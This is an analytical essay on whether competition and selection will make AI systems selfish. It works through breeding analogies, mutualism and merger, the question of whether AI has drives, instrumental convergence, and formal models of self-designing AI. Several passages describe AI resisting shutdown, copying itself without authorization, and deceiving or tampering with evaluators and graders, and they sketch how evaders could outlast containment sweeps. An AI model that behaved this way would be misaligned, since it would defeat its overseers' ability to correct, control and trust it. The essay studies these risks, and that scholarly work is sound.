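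They warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". An army that selects the AI systems that are best at killing controls their reproduction completely and still ends up with dangerous systems. The reply from domestication therefore claims only that the traits of AI systems will follow the criteria people apply, and it leaves open what those criteria will be.

Market competition could still select for traits that no single company wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

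These cases refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous. How well they carry over to AI depends partly on who suffers when something goes wrong. Airline passengers can die if the product they choose fails, so they have a strong reason to prefer safe airlines. Someone who buys an AI agent to trade or negotiate may gain from conduct that harms other people. Nuclear power resembles the AI case more closely, since a reactor's neighbors bear much of the danger whether or not they buy its electricity. Strict regulation had to supply the pressure for safety in that industry.

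Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI could be harder to regulate than reactors because it has far more uses and its developers don't understand its inner workings. They reply that many uses will bring many kinds of testing, and that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. Those breeders sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

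Deception is a harder problem for Boudry and Friederich, because an AI system that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness. They object that this reasoning is close to circular, since a system would already have to be selfish to have a motive to hide it. But training might produce a few selfish systems by accident, and tests that caught only those that hid it badly would leave the others to spread. Boudry and Friederich's stronger objection is that a Darwinian account needs concealed selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

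Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for feral AI. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would expect the systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that highly intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, so people could lose control without blind selection returning. That would preserve their thesis about natural selection, but it would not make people any safer.

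### The 2026 exchange

*Evolvable AI*, a warning by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on April 20, 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between breeding and blind selection, but they think current research is moving AI from breeding toward blind selection, and that breeding is less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich suppose. PNAS later published a commentary by Boudry and their reply to it. Boudry's fullest answer is *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the essay he condensed for the commentary.

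Their main objection is that AI developers select for different traits than farmers do. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarizes the paper's argument in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect people's ability to control their reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. AI may not even need high intelligence to manipulate people, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any.

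Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without being any harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The example does show that a program can become skilled at a task without becoming ambitious. But a chess program cannot act outside the game and learns nothing about the people who run it. An agent that writes software and uses the internet has some of the abilities it would need to evade control, whatever its motives. Boudry also assumes that instrumental convergence is wrong. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the magazine version of his essay, says that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about thought and motivation. A reader who finds it more plausible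 than Boudry does has less reason to be reassured by his reply.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues put more weight on the limits of testing. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behavior, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer that tries 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then give the model a billion tasks, about a thousand will end in disaster. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is a real risk but points out that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behavior and appearance, without understanding what produced either. The methods are comparable, but a developer's mistake is present in every copy of the model, while a breeder's affects one litter.

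The two sides also disagree about who does the breeding. When a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of users can copy and modify the model. Some platforms will favor versions that hold people's attention, and criminals will favor versions that are good at attacking computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that it looks like the history of farming, in which thousands of breeders with different tastes created medieval crop varieties. Such diversity makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. A system bred to be addictive reflects its makers' greed, just as cigarettes do.

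He is probably right about convergence, but one dangerous lineage may be enough to do great harm. If each of 100 independent breeders has a 1% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The July reply doesn't return to this point.

The original paper claims that developers already see language models deceive. Boudry considers this premature, because models trained on human writing produce deceptive text where a story calls for it, just as they profess love in a romance. He argues that deception in the biological sense requires that the deceiver's own reproduction depend on it, and that a deployed model's propagation does not depend on how well it deceives. This last claim is too strong. Customers keep products that seem to work, so a model that hides its mistakes could be used more than one that admits them.

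Boudry adds that deception lowers a model's fitness because developers retrain models they catch deceiving. Retraining does favor honest models if developers catch most deception, but if they catch only the obvious cases, it favors subtler deception.

The warning that imperfect containment breeds resistance relies on a similar process. Suppose there are a million feral copies of an AI system, and 100 of them have a heritable ability to evade detection. Each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the evaders. After two sweeps, about 100 ordinary copies and 81 evaders remain. The defenders have destroyed more than 99.9% of the population, but the evaders' share has risen from 0.01% to about 45%. If the survivors multiply, the next sweep will remove a much smaller share of the copies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to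 antibiotics and conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete.

Boudry accepts that selection could produce selfish AI but does not expect it to cause a catastrophe. He argues that the closest existing parallel to feral AI is the computer virus, and that attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades without a disaster. He expects cybersecurity experts, helped by domesticated AI, to hunt down feral systems, and sees an existential threat only if one system improves so fast that nobody can respond. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The history of computer viruses is evidence that an arms race can stay under control, but it is limited evidence about AI. People write computer viruses, and most viruses don't produce new variants on their own, so defenders have rarely faced an opponent that evolves by itself.

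The original paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step toward open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that decide which of those agents reproduce. In July, Müller and colleagues added two experiments. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in the other, language models broke into vulnerable computers and copied themselves without authorization. The researchers concede that these abilities did not evolve. But Boudry's case depends on people controlling reproduction, so evidence that AI systems can copy themselves without permission is more directly relevant to it than anything else in the exchange. His later rejoinder doesn't discuss the experiments.

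The original paper also raised the question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, whereas AI has been under domestication from the start. Müller and his coauthors replied that they meant people knew the routes by which new animal diseases arise and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes. As Müller and his coauthors explain it, the comparison is about regulation, and it gives no estimate of when AI might escape control.

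The July reply opens with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry answers that the principle tends to leave out what people lose by forgoing a technology, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. He allows for a narrower rule against truly catastrophic and irreversible risks. Precaution can justify a safeguard, but it is no reason to raise the estimate of risk, since an inexpensive safeguard can be worthwhile whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 20%. The reply also cites the agreement between its authors and Hendrycks as a cause for alarm, but their paper draws on his, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

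By July the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both hold that breeding and blind selection lead to different results, that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous, and that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry even finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through an accident or malice. They still disagree about how soon that might happen and how much damage it would do.

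Rana and Singh, in a letter to PNAS that month, argued that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and blind selection until someone makes it measurable. They would check an AI system for five properties:

- the ability to start new copies of itself
- changes that persist from one copy to the next
- a source of variation, such as rewriting its own code
- pressures that favor some variants over others
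- access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers

They also want developers to keep lineage records and prohibit agents from deploying themselves or acquiring cloud computing on their own. With a checklist like this, observers could report which of the five properties a given system has, and the argument about proximity could then rest on evidence.

### Foxes bred for tameness

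The analogy with domestication can be tested against breeding experiments. In the best-known one, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out in 1959 to domesticate silver foxes in Novosibirsk. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* reports that the researchers took foxes from fur farms, first removed fearful and aggressive animals from the breeding population, and then selected for friendliness to people. They also tried to limit inbreeding. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they bred from about the tamest 10% of each generation.

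Breeding from the tamest 10% of foxes is strong selection. If tameness follows a bell curve, those foxes average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If their offspring keep a third of that advantage, the average rises by almost 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or nearly six standard deviations over ten generations if the variation lasts. The foxes did respond quickly over the first ten generations. Foxes in the present tame population, which has about 300 breeding members, are eager for human contact and behave much like puppies.

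The foxes' bodies changed too, although the breeders had selected for behavior. *Human Social Evolution* lists floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and less seasonal mating among the changes. Belyaev had predicted that physical changes would accompany tameness, and many biologists came to regard the experiment as a reconstruction of how domestication works.

Later critics question that reading, partly because the founders were not wild animals. *Human Social Evolution* points out that their ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years, and *Being a Dog* traces them to Canadian farm foxes that breeders had selected for docility over more than 50 generations. The speed of the response to selection also suggests that the experiment was concentrating tendencies the founders already had. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*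 disputes that tameness links the physical traits common to domesticated animals.

Breeders who selected foxes directly for friendliness to people got friendlier foxes, and none of these criticisms undermines that finding, which is the one that matters most for AI. The experiment also qualifies the claim that farmers select only for traits unrelated to control, because these breeders selected for little besides controllability. AI developers want obedience and greater ability at once, and the experiment provides no evidence about selecting for both. A fox also could not work out what the test was for and act tame until it was over. The experiment therefore supports the reply from domestication where developers can measure the trait they want, but it provides little evidence about systems that might recognize they are being tested.

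### Hens bred for eggs

Laying hens are a harder test, because breeders got a trait they did not intend. For decades, poultry companies selected hens for high egg production. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes a commercial strain, Dekalb XL, in which more than 20 years of selection raised egg production significantly. Over the same period, deaths linked to aggression, feather pecking and cannibalism rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks.

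An invented example shows how choosing the best layers could do this. Nine hens share a cage, and each lays 200 eggs a year if all are peaceful. An aggressive hen lays 20 more by taking extra feed, but each of her eight cagemates lays 10 fewer. If one hen is aggressive, she lays 220 eggs and the others lay 190, so a breeder who picks the best layer picks her. If all nine are aggressive, each lays only 140. A breeder who compares whole cages would choose the peaceful hens, because their cage produces 1,800 eggs, compared with 1,740 from the cage with one aggressor and 1,260 from the cage with nine.

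The geneticist William Muir tried this second method in an experiment that began in 1982. He housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected each family as a group (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*. Muir also kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages, where no hen could hurt another.

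| Group-selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than control hens kept alone (9.1%). Most of the gain in eggs came from survival, which doubled, while the rate of laying rose by less than a third. Muir therefore raised production mainly by breeding hens that could live together.

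His experiment did not include a line selected for individual laying under the same conditions, so the contrast between the two methods relies partly on other birds. Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behavior of three stocks with intact beaks: a commercial strain, an unselected control, and a line bred from that control by family performance over seven generations. The last two share ancestry, so they are the fairest comparison. In a test of such hens in communal cages, Grit's *Breed Gentler Laying Hens* gives annual mortality of 20% for the gentler line and 54% for the control. Better Farming gives 89% for commercial birds. The commercial birds' higher mortality fits the claim that choosing the best individual layers favors aggression, but other differences between the strains may explain part of the gap.

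Selection for productivity doesn't always have this effect. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* describes hens bred for egg production as more dominant and aggressive, but hens that use feed efficiently as less aggressive. Evidence from other species also indicates that the level of selection matters. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments in which selecting whole groups changed population size in flour beetles and leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis*, while selecting individuals did not.

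The hens count against any version of the domestication reply that treats human control as sufficient. People controlled every step of the birds' reproduction and wanted only eggs, yet they bred hens that killed each other. The selfishness Hendrycks worries about can therefore arise without feral AI or blind selection, if developers reward individual performance and the harms fall on others. The experiment also supports Boudry and Friederich, because when Muir changed the selection criterion, the harm fell by almost 90% in four generations.

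For AI, the comparison applies best to agents that work side by side, such as trading systems in one market or coding agents on one project. If a developer scores each agent separately, an agent can gain by shifting work or blame onto the others. Scoring the team as a whole would remove that advantage, but the team would still have an incentive to exploit outsiders. Copies of a chatbot that talk to different customers have no teammates to harm, so scoring them individually doesn't create this problem.

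## The arguments that evolution points to cooperative AI or to AI without drives

People offer two arguments against the fear that competition will make AI selfish. One is that AI takes part in evolution, and evolution favors cooperation between species. The other is that AI never went through natural selection and so has no urge to survive or dominate. These arguments start from opposite premises about whether AI evolves, so evidence for one doesn't support the other. Someone could consistently expect AI to be cooperative if it evolves and free of drives if it doesn't, but they would have to defend each prediction separately.

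### Mutualism between species

Richards and colleagues reach their forecast of mutualism by considering three ways one species can drive another extinct: competing for resources, hunting or overconsuming the other species, and changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its resources, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate. They add that a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needs people, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity.

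That last step describes an AI system that wants to continue existing and works out what that requires. It isn't about selection, and according to the argument from absent drives, AI has no such desire.

The evolutionary part of the case is that natural selection is very likely to produce mutualism. Mutualisms are common. In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, an interview about his book of the same name, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher and one of the essay's four authors, gives the example of termites, which can eat wood because organisms in their guts digest it. But parasites and predators are common too, so the theory doesn't favor mutualism until someone specifies the conditions. One of the essay's examples also counts against the claim. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists think helped cause the loss of three-quarters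 of all species. Richards and colleagues use this case to show that less intelligent species can wipe out more intelligent ones, but it also shows that living things can destroy others as a side effect.

A mutualism can break down when one partner starts to do better without the other. Hamilton's rule explains how kinship can sustain cooperation among relatives, but partners of different species aren't kin, so each has to gain from the exchange itself. Suppose a lineage of AI systems earns 10 units of computing time by serving people and spends 3 of them on the work, which leaves 7 for running more copies. If it could obtain only 2 units without people, selection would favor lineages that serve them. If automation raised that figure to 8, selection would favor lineages that stopped serving people, even if no system was ever hostile to them.

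Richards and colleagues accept something close to this. They say a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous if machines ran every mine, shipping route, power plant and chip factory. They expect such an economy to be a long way off and regard each major step toward it as a checkpoint at which people could intervene. Hendrycks's worry about reciprocity concerns the same future, so the two sides disagree less about mutualism than about how long AI will depend on people and whether people would stop at the checkpoints. Companies have a reason to keep going if automating another step saves them money.

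Dependence also protects people less than the essay implies. AI needs the workers who run chip factories and power grids, but it doesn't need most of humanity. And biologists measure the gains from mutualism in fitness, not in well-being. By that measure, chickens have benefited greatly from people, because breeding them for meat and eggs has raised their number to more than 20 billion.

### Evolution by merger

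Agüera y Arcas gives partnership an even larger role in *What Is Intelligence?* (MIT Press, 2025). His central idea is symbiogenesis, the merging of small replicating things into larger ones. According to Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), the abstract of one of his lectures, such mergers may be the source of novelty in biological evolution, and his team has also observed them in experiments with computer programs. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?* reports that he regards brains and AI as later stages of the same process.

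This idea builds on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry (later a coauthor of *Evolvable AI*) set out in 1995. In such a transition, entities that once replicated independently come to replicate only as parts of a larger unit. For example, genes joined to form chromosomes, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants.

The standard example of a merger between unrelated partners is the eukaryotic cell, the complex cell that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It began as two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that lived and reproduced separately. One ended up inside the other, perhaps by being swallowed or by invading. From then on the two reproduced together, so selection acted on the pair. The archaeon's descendants became the cell's nucleus, which holds most of its genes, and the bacterium's became mitochondria,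 which supply its energy. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) considers the merger an indisputable fact, because genes in the nucleus match those of living archaea and genes in mitochondria match those of living bacteria.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that people and AI could merge in a similar way. As the two come to depend on each other, they might function as one individual, with selection acting on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs Rainey and Hochberg point to: AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train AI, which shapes their behavior in return, and people rely on it for memory and decisions. They imagine a future in which people would provide reproduction and energy while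 AI handled information.

The theory of major transitions supports the forecast that people will merge with AI less than its list of examples suggests. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted the rise of human societies as a major transition, and so does Agüera y Arcas, according to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). But *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that critics have since rejected that example, because people who join a society don't become parts of a larger individual. Cooperation among people is therefore a poor precedent for a merger with AI.

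### What a merger requires and what it costs

Living together isn't enough to align two partners' interests. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells. When they chose the wells at random, the green cells, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells whose mixture was closest to even, both strains survived. These strains had no prior partnership to break down, but the result shows that for a pair to stay together, selection has to act on the combination, and the combination has to leave offspring that resemble it.

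People and today's AI systems don't meet that condition. One model serves millions of users, its successor replaces it for all of them, and children don't inherit their parents' chatbot. Rainey points out that a law could change this by making everyone own an AI device and copy its contents to their children's devices, though he worries that states or religious groups would tamper with what people passed on. Even with such a law, selection would act on these pairs of people and AIs at the pace of human reproduction. Ten generations take about 250 years, so this argument is little help in predicting how AI will behave in the coming decades.

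Companies offer a faster route. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, imagines a firm that encodes its routines, training and decisions in an AI system. Someone could copy the system into a new firm, which would recruit its own staff and resemble its parent. Competition would then favor the combinations of business and AI that reproduce most reliably. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep people to the extent that they comply with the AI's routines, a close partnership that few employees would find reassuring.

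In every known transition to a new kind of individual, the parts lost autonomy. Mitochondria gave up most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, because nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will be in charge at the end. Agüera y Arcas makes the same comparison more hopefully in *What is Intelligence?* (2025), a recorded Long Now Foundation talk, where he expects human thought to find a new role, as the ancestors of mitochondria did. Similarly, Hochberg says in the Max Planck announcement that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organization. The three agree about the biology but differ over whether the outcome would be good, which evolutionary theory can't settle.

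A lineage that starts out as part of a larger individual can also become harmful to it. Transmissible cancers arise from an animal's own cells, escape the controls on growth, and then spread between animals as parasites. Rainey cites examples in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. These cancers count against the idea that AI will remain cooperative with people because people made it.

The examples of successful merger also come from a biased sample, since partnerships that failed left few traces. Suppose 1,000 pairs of microbes began living together, 999 separated or ended with one partner killing the other, and the last pair merged and gave rise to all complex life. Every complex cell alive today would descend from a successful merger, even though only one pair in a thousand merged. The definition of an individual adds to the bias. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*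 defines an individual partly by its low level of internal conflict, so a partnership that broke down through conflict would never be counted among the examples.

Agüera y Arcas replies that mergers happen all the time, and he counts every stretch of viral DNA in an animal's genome as one. But those stretches are the remains of infections, so his count makes mergers look more common by including relationships that began as attacks. It also leaves out the hosts that the viruses killed. The record of mergers shows that very different organisms can form lasting partnerships, but it gives almost no information about how likely people and AI are to form one.

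### AI that never had to survive

The argument that evolution points to AI without drives starts from a distinction between intelligence and the desire for power. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Since both sexes are intelligent, Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

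Boudry and Friederich compare AI with intelligent aliens, which would plausibly share human vices such as the hunger for power because a ruthlessly competitive process would have produced them. Optimists about AI think this is where the analogy fails.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler compares natural selection with the selection that shapes AI. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no offspring, so self-preservation underlies everything else about it. AI developers keep the weights that reduce errors on training tasks, the designs that learn efficiently and the training methods that yield useful models. None of these criteria rewards a system for its own persistence. A program trained to win a game, for example, isn't trained to want to play. Many applications also assemble dozens of models for one job and break up the group afterward,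 which leaves no lasting individual to preserve. Drexler thinks that even a product that has to remember things needs only its knowledge to persist, not a self, since separate copies can pool what they learn.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen also gives an account of where drives come from. A living thing has to keep food and energy flowing through it or die. Evolution has therefore given animals internal substitutes for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the berry can kill it. An AI system has nothing comparable. If the electricity failed, Heylighen says, the system would stop, and only the data center's staff would try to restore the power. He concludes that AI's preferences are acquired and that it has no inherent values.

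These accounts give good reasons to think that AI lacks the cause that gave animals their drives, but something else may produce drives in AI. Natural selection also gave animals their intelligence, and Zador and LeCun accept that AI can have intelligence without it. They could answer that developers pursue intelligence on purpose, whereas hardly anyone wants a program that resists being switched off. That makes self-preservation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose natural selection would give a system self-preserving behavior with a probability of 30%, and all other causes together would independently do so with a probability of 20%. The probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, with both at work, and 20% without natural selection.

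### Other sources of self-preservation

In a note to his essay, Drexler accepts that agency can have other causes, and lists reinforcement learning, imitation of human behavior, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure on AI and the companies that use it. He calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks it is easier to deal with than an inborn drive, because developers can change the training, the design or the rules. That advantage helps only if someone notices the behavior. Until then, a learned habit of avoiding shutdown could do as much damage as an inborn drive to avoid it.

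Imitation is the most important source of drives in language models, and Zador and LeCun, writing in 2019, did not discuss it. Drexler points out that these models learn from the writing of people who value their lives and pursue power and resources. The models can reproduce such patterns when the context calls for them. Heylighen expects the opposite effect. He argues that most authors write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that continues a text plausibly will tend to continue it ethically. In his view, a model asked to maximize paperclip production would never propose making paperclips from human flesh.

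Both effects can occur in the same model. A direct question about killing resembles the many texts that condemn it. An agent that discovers a plan to replace it is in a situation familiar from many novels, often ones in which the machine fights back. Heylighen's examples are mostly direct questions, so they are weak evidence about how an agent would behave in that situation.

Drexler and Heylighen think that selection for usefulness has its own dangers. Drexler compares it to social media algorithms, which have spread addiction and polarization while doing what their designers selected them to do. Heylighen cites chatbot users who became psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their delusions. A system without drives could still cause these harms.

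### The reply from instrumental convergence

The best-known reply to the argument from absent drives is instrumental convergence. If survival and resources help with almost any goal, a capable agent with a goal would notice this and, unless something stopped it, would try to survive and gain resources. It would not need an instinct for self-preservation, because it would reach the same behavior by reasoning.

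The argument is strongest for long tasks and for agents that care about little besides finishing them. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a job, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Disabling the switch would remove that risk but create a 5% chance of failure, so it would raise the agent's probability of finishing from 80% to 95%. For a one-minute job with a one in 10,000 chance of interruption, disabling the switch would lower the probability from 99.99% to 95%. An agent that also cared about obeying its operators might leave the switch alone in both cases.

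Drexler objects that writers often omit a condition from the instrumental convergence argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the argument its best-known form, was describing agents that act on final goals, so it doesn't cover a system that can reason about goals without pursuing any. Drexler is right, and this limits what the argument can predict about a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

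Heylighen's more ambitious objection is that no intelligent system could maximize a single goal. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than there are particles in the universe. Real life offers even more possibilities. An AI system trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and much else, and would never finish. People and language models avoid this problem, he argues, because many partly conflicting values direct their attention to what is relevant.

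This shows that a perfect maximizer is impossible, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. Chess programs pursue a single goal very successfully while examining a tiny fraction of possible games. An agent can likewise deal with an obstacle it has already seen, such as a scheduled shutdown, without listing every other obstacle. Broad subgoals can also reduce computation. People save money without working out everything they might spend it on, because money is useful for most purposes.

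### Boudry's objection about unified goals

Boudry thinks that nearly all takeover scenarios assume a unified agent without argument. In his view, evolved creatures have goals in the sense of lasting drives that hold across situations and belong to a coherent self, whereas digital systems have goals only in the sense of narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. For example, a language model does nothing unless someone prompts it.

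Boudry takes up a similar complaint by Séb Krier of Google about Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Krier objected that the scenario treats advanced AI as a unitary entity with its own drives. The group answered that it predicts many AI systems with many different goals, and that developers talk about their models' motivations because this helps predict what the models will do. Boudry replies that the group misread "unitary", which referred to the coherence of each system, not the number of systems. He is right about that, but the group's point about prediction doesn't depend on what "unitary" meant. If describing a system as wanting something predicts its behavior better than other descriptions, the description is useful whether or not the system has a self.

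An agent can also have conflicting aims and still seek to preserve itself. Heylighen observes that people pursue conflicting aims, such as eating and losing weight, yet nearly all of them avoid death and seek income, because both serve most of their aims. An AI system would need only enough coherence to keep working toward a target for the length of a task. Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that competence brings this coherence, because a system that can complete long tasks has to keep finding ways around obstacles. In the discussion there, one participant grants that language models show no preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to give them some. Agent software now routinely tries to do this. A reader of Boudry's essay makes the related point that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle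 has been doubling about every seven months.

Boudry's objection is strongest against scenarios in which any sufficiently intelligent system develops lifelong ambitions. It is weaker against an agent that has worked on one project for weeks and resists interruption. Such an agent might stop trying to preserve itself once the project ended, but it could do serious harm before then.

People can partly decide which of these systems exist. Drexler proposes dividing large projects among AI systems with separate roles. Some would draft alternative plans, others would help people evaluate them, and others would carry out limited tasks with limited authority, so that no single system pursued the whole goal. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* considers an earlier version of this idea and accepts that advanced AI need not seek power by default, but warns of possible pressures toward systems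 that do. The competition Hendrycks describes is one such pressure, since a company saves staff time by letting a single agent run a whole project.

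## Mathematical models of AI populations that copy and compete

Hendrycks used examples and verbal argument to make his case that competition will select selfish AI. In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that this wasn't enough for someone who put the probability of doom above 80%. He wanted a formal model like those common in evolutionary biology and economics. He thought it should account for the fact that people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. It should also account for people's ability to give AI systems incentives, much as an employer writes a contract for an employee whose effort is hard to observe.

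Two such models appeared in 2026. In April, Kenneth Harris published *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, and in November Lo and Zhao modeled AI lineages that need people's help to recover from failures. In both models, people control some or all of the resources that AI systems need to multiply, which is a version of Cowen's first fact. Neither model analyzes contracts, although Lo and Zhao allow people to reward helpful systems.

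### Programs that design their successors

Harris's model starts with one program that can design others. Each program has some probability of proposing each possible successor, and the successors propose successors of their own. They form a branching tree in which no line returns to an earlier design. People can't control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power to give its descendants, using either automatic tests or their own judgment. That amount is the program's fitness.

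A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, which is the average growth factor of its whole line of descent:

lineage exponent = (average fitness in generation 1 × generation 2 × … × generation t)^(1/t), as t grows without limit

Suppose program A has a fitness of 10 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage exponent is 1.5 and B's is 2. B's line overtakes A's in the seventh generation and is 47 times as large by the twentieth. A developer who looked only at how well each program performed would have chosen A.

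Fitness can fall to zero in this model if every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, because people then have no alternatives to choose from. Fisher's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when offspring are as fit as their parents. Harris finds such a decline counterintuitive, but points out that a temporary loss of fitness could be necessary to reach a better design.

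He then adds a condition called η-locking, which guarantees that fitness rises in the long run. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies. Suppose η is 10% and a program with a fitness of 5 otherwise designs successors with a fitness of 1. Its locked copies make up 10% of the first generation, 36% of the second, 74% of the third and 93% of the fourth. Harris proves that average fitness then approaches the highest level any reachable program can have, provided that level is finite. If fitness has no finite limit, new designs can keep overtaking the locked ones while producing many unfit successors. A developer that archives its best model and goes back to it when a successor performs worse comes close to meeting the condition. But even when average fitness is near its maximum,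 a few dangerous programs may remain, and one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

To study deception, Harris gives each program two separately inherited traits, ability and skill at deceiving its human evaluators. Fitness is the sum of their contributions. Under locking, selection pushes both traits to their maximum. The table tracks four invented types that copy themselves exactly and start out equally common.

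| Type | Fitness from ability | Fitness from deception | Total fitness | Share after 5 generations | Share after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, honest | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Less able, deceptive | 4 | 2 | 6 | 16% | 5% |
| More able, honest | 6 | 0 | 6 | 16% | 5% |
| More able, deceptive | 6 | 2 | 8 | 66% | 90% |

The capable, honest programs shrink from a quarter of the population to a twentieth, although they perform as well as the winners. If deception stopped fooling anyone and contributed nothing, half the population would still be deceptive after ten generations, because nothing would select against it. The honest programs would win only if evaluators caught deception often enough to make its contribution negative.

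Harris's theorem assumes much of what it concludes. If deception adds to fitness without reducing ability, we would expect selection to favor it. But the theorem does count against the hope that strong selection for ability would eliminate deception. That could still happen if the two traits compete, for example because maintaining a deception makes a system worse at its job, but Harris assumes that they don't.

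Harris provisionally advises allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgment. Systems might still exploit loopholes in the tests, but selection would no longer favor deceiving people in particular. This may be less of an improvement than it sounds, since Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems, alliances, merged code and changes in people's behavior, so it can't show how these would affect the result.

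### Helping people as insurance

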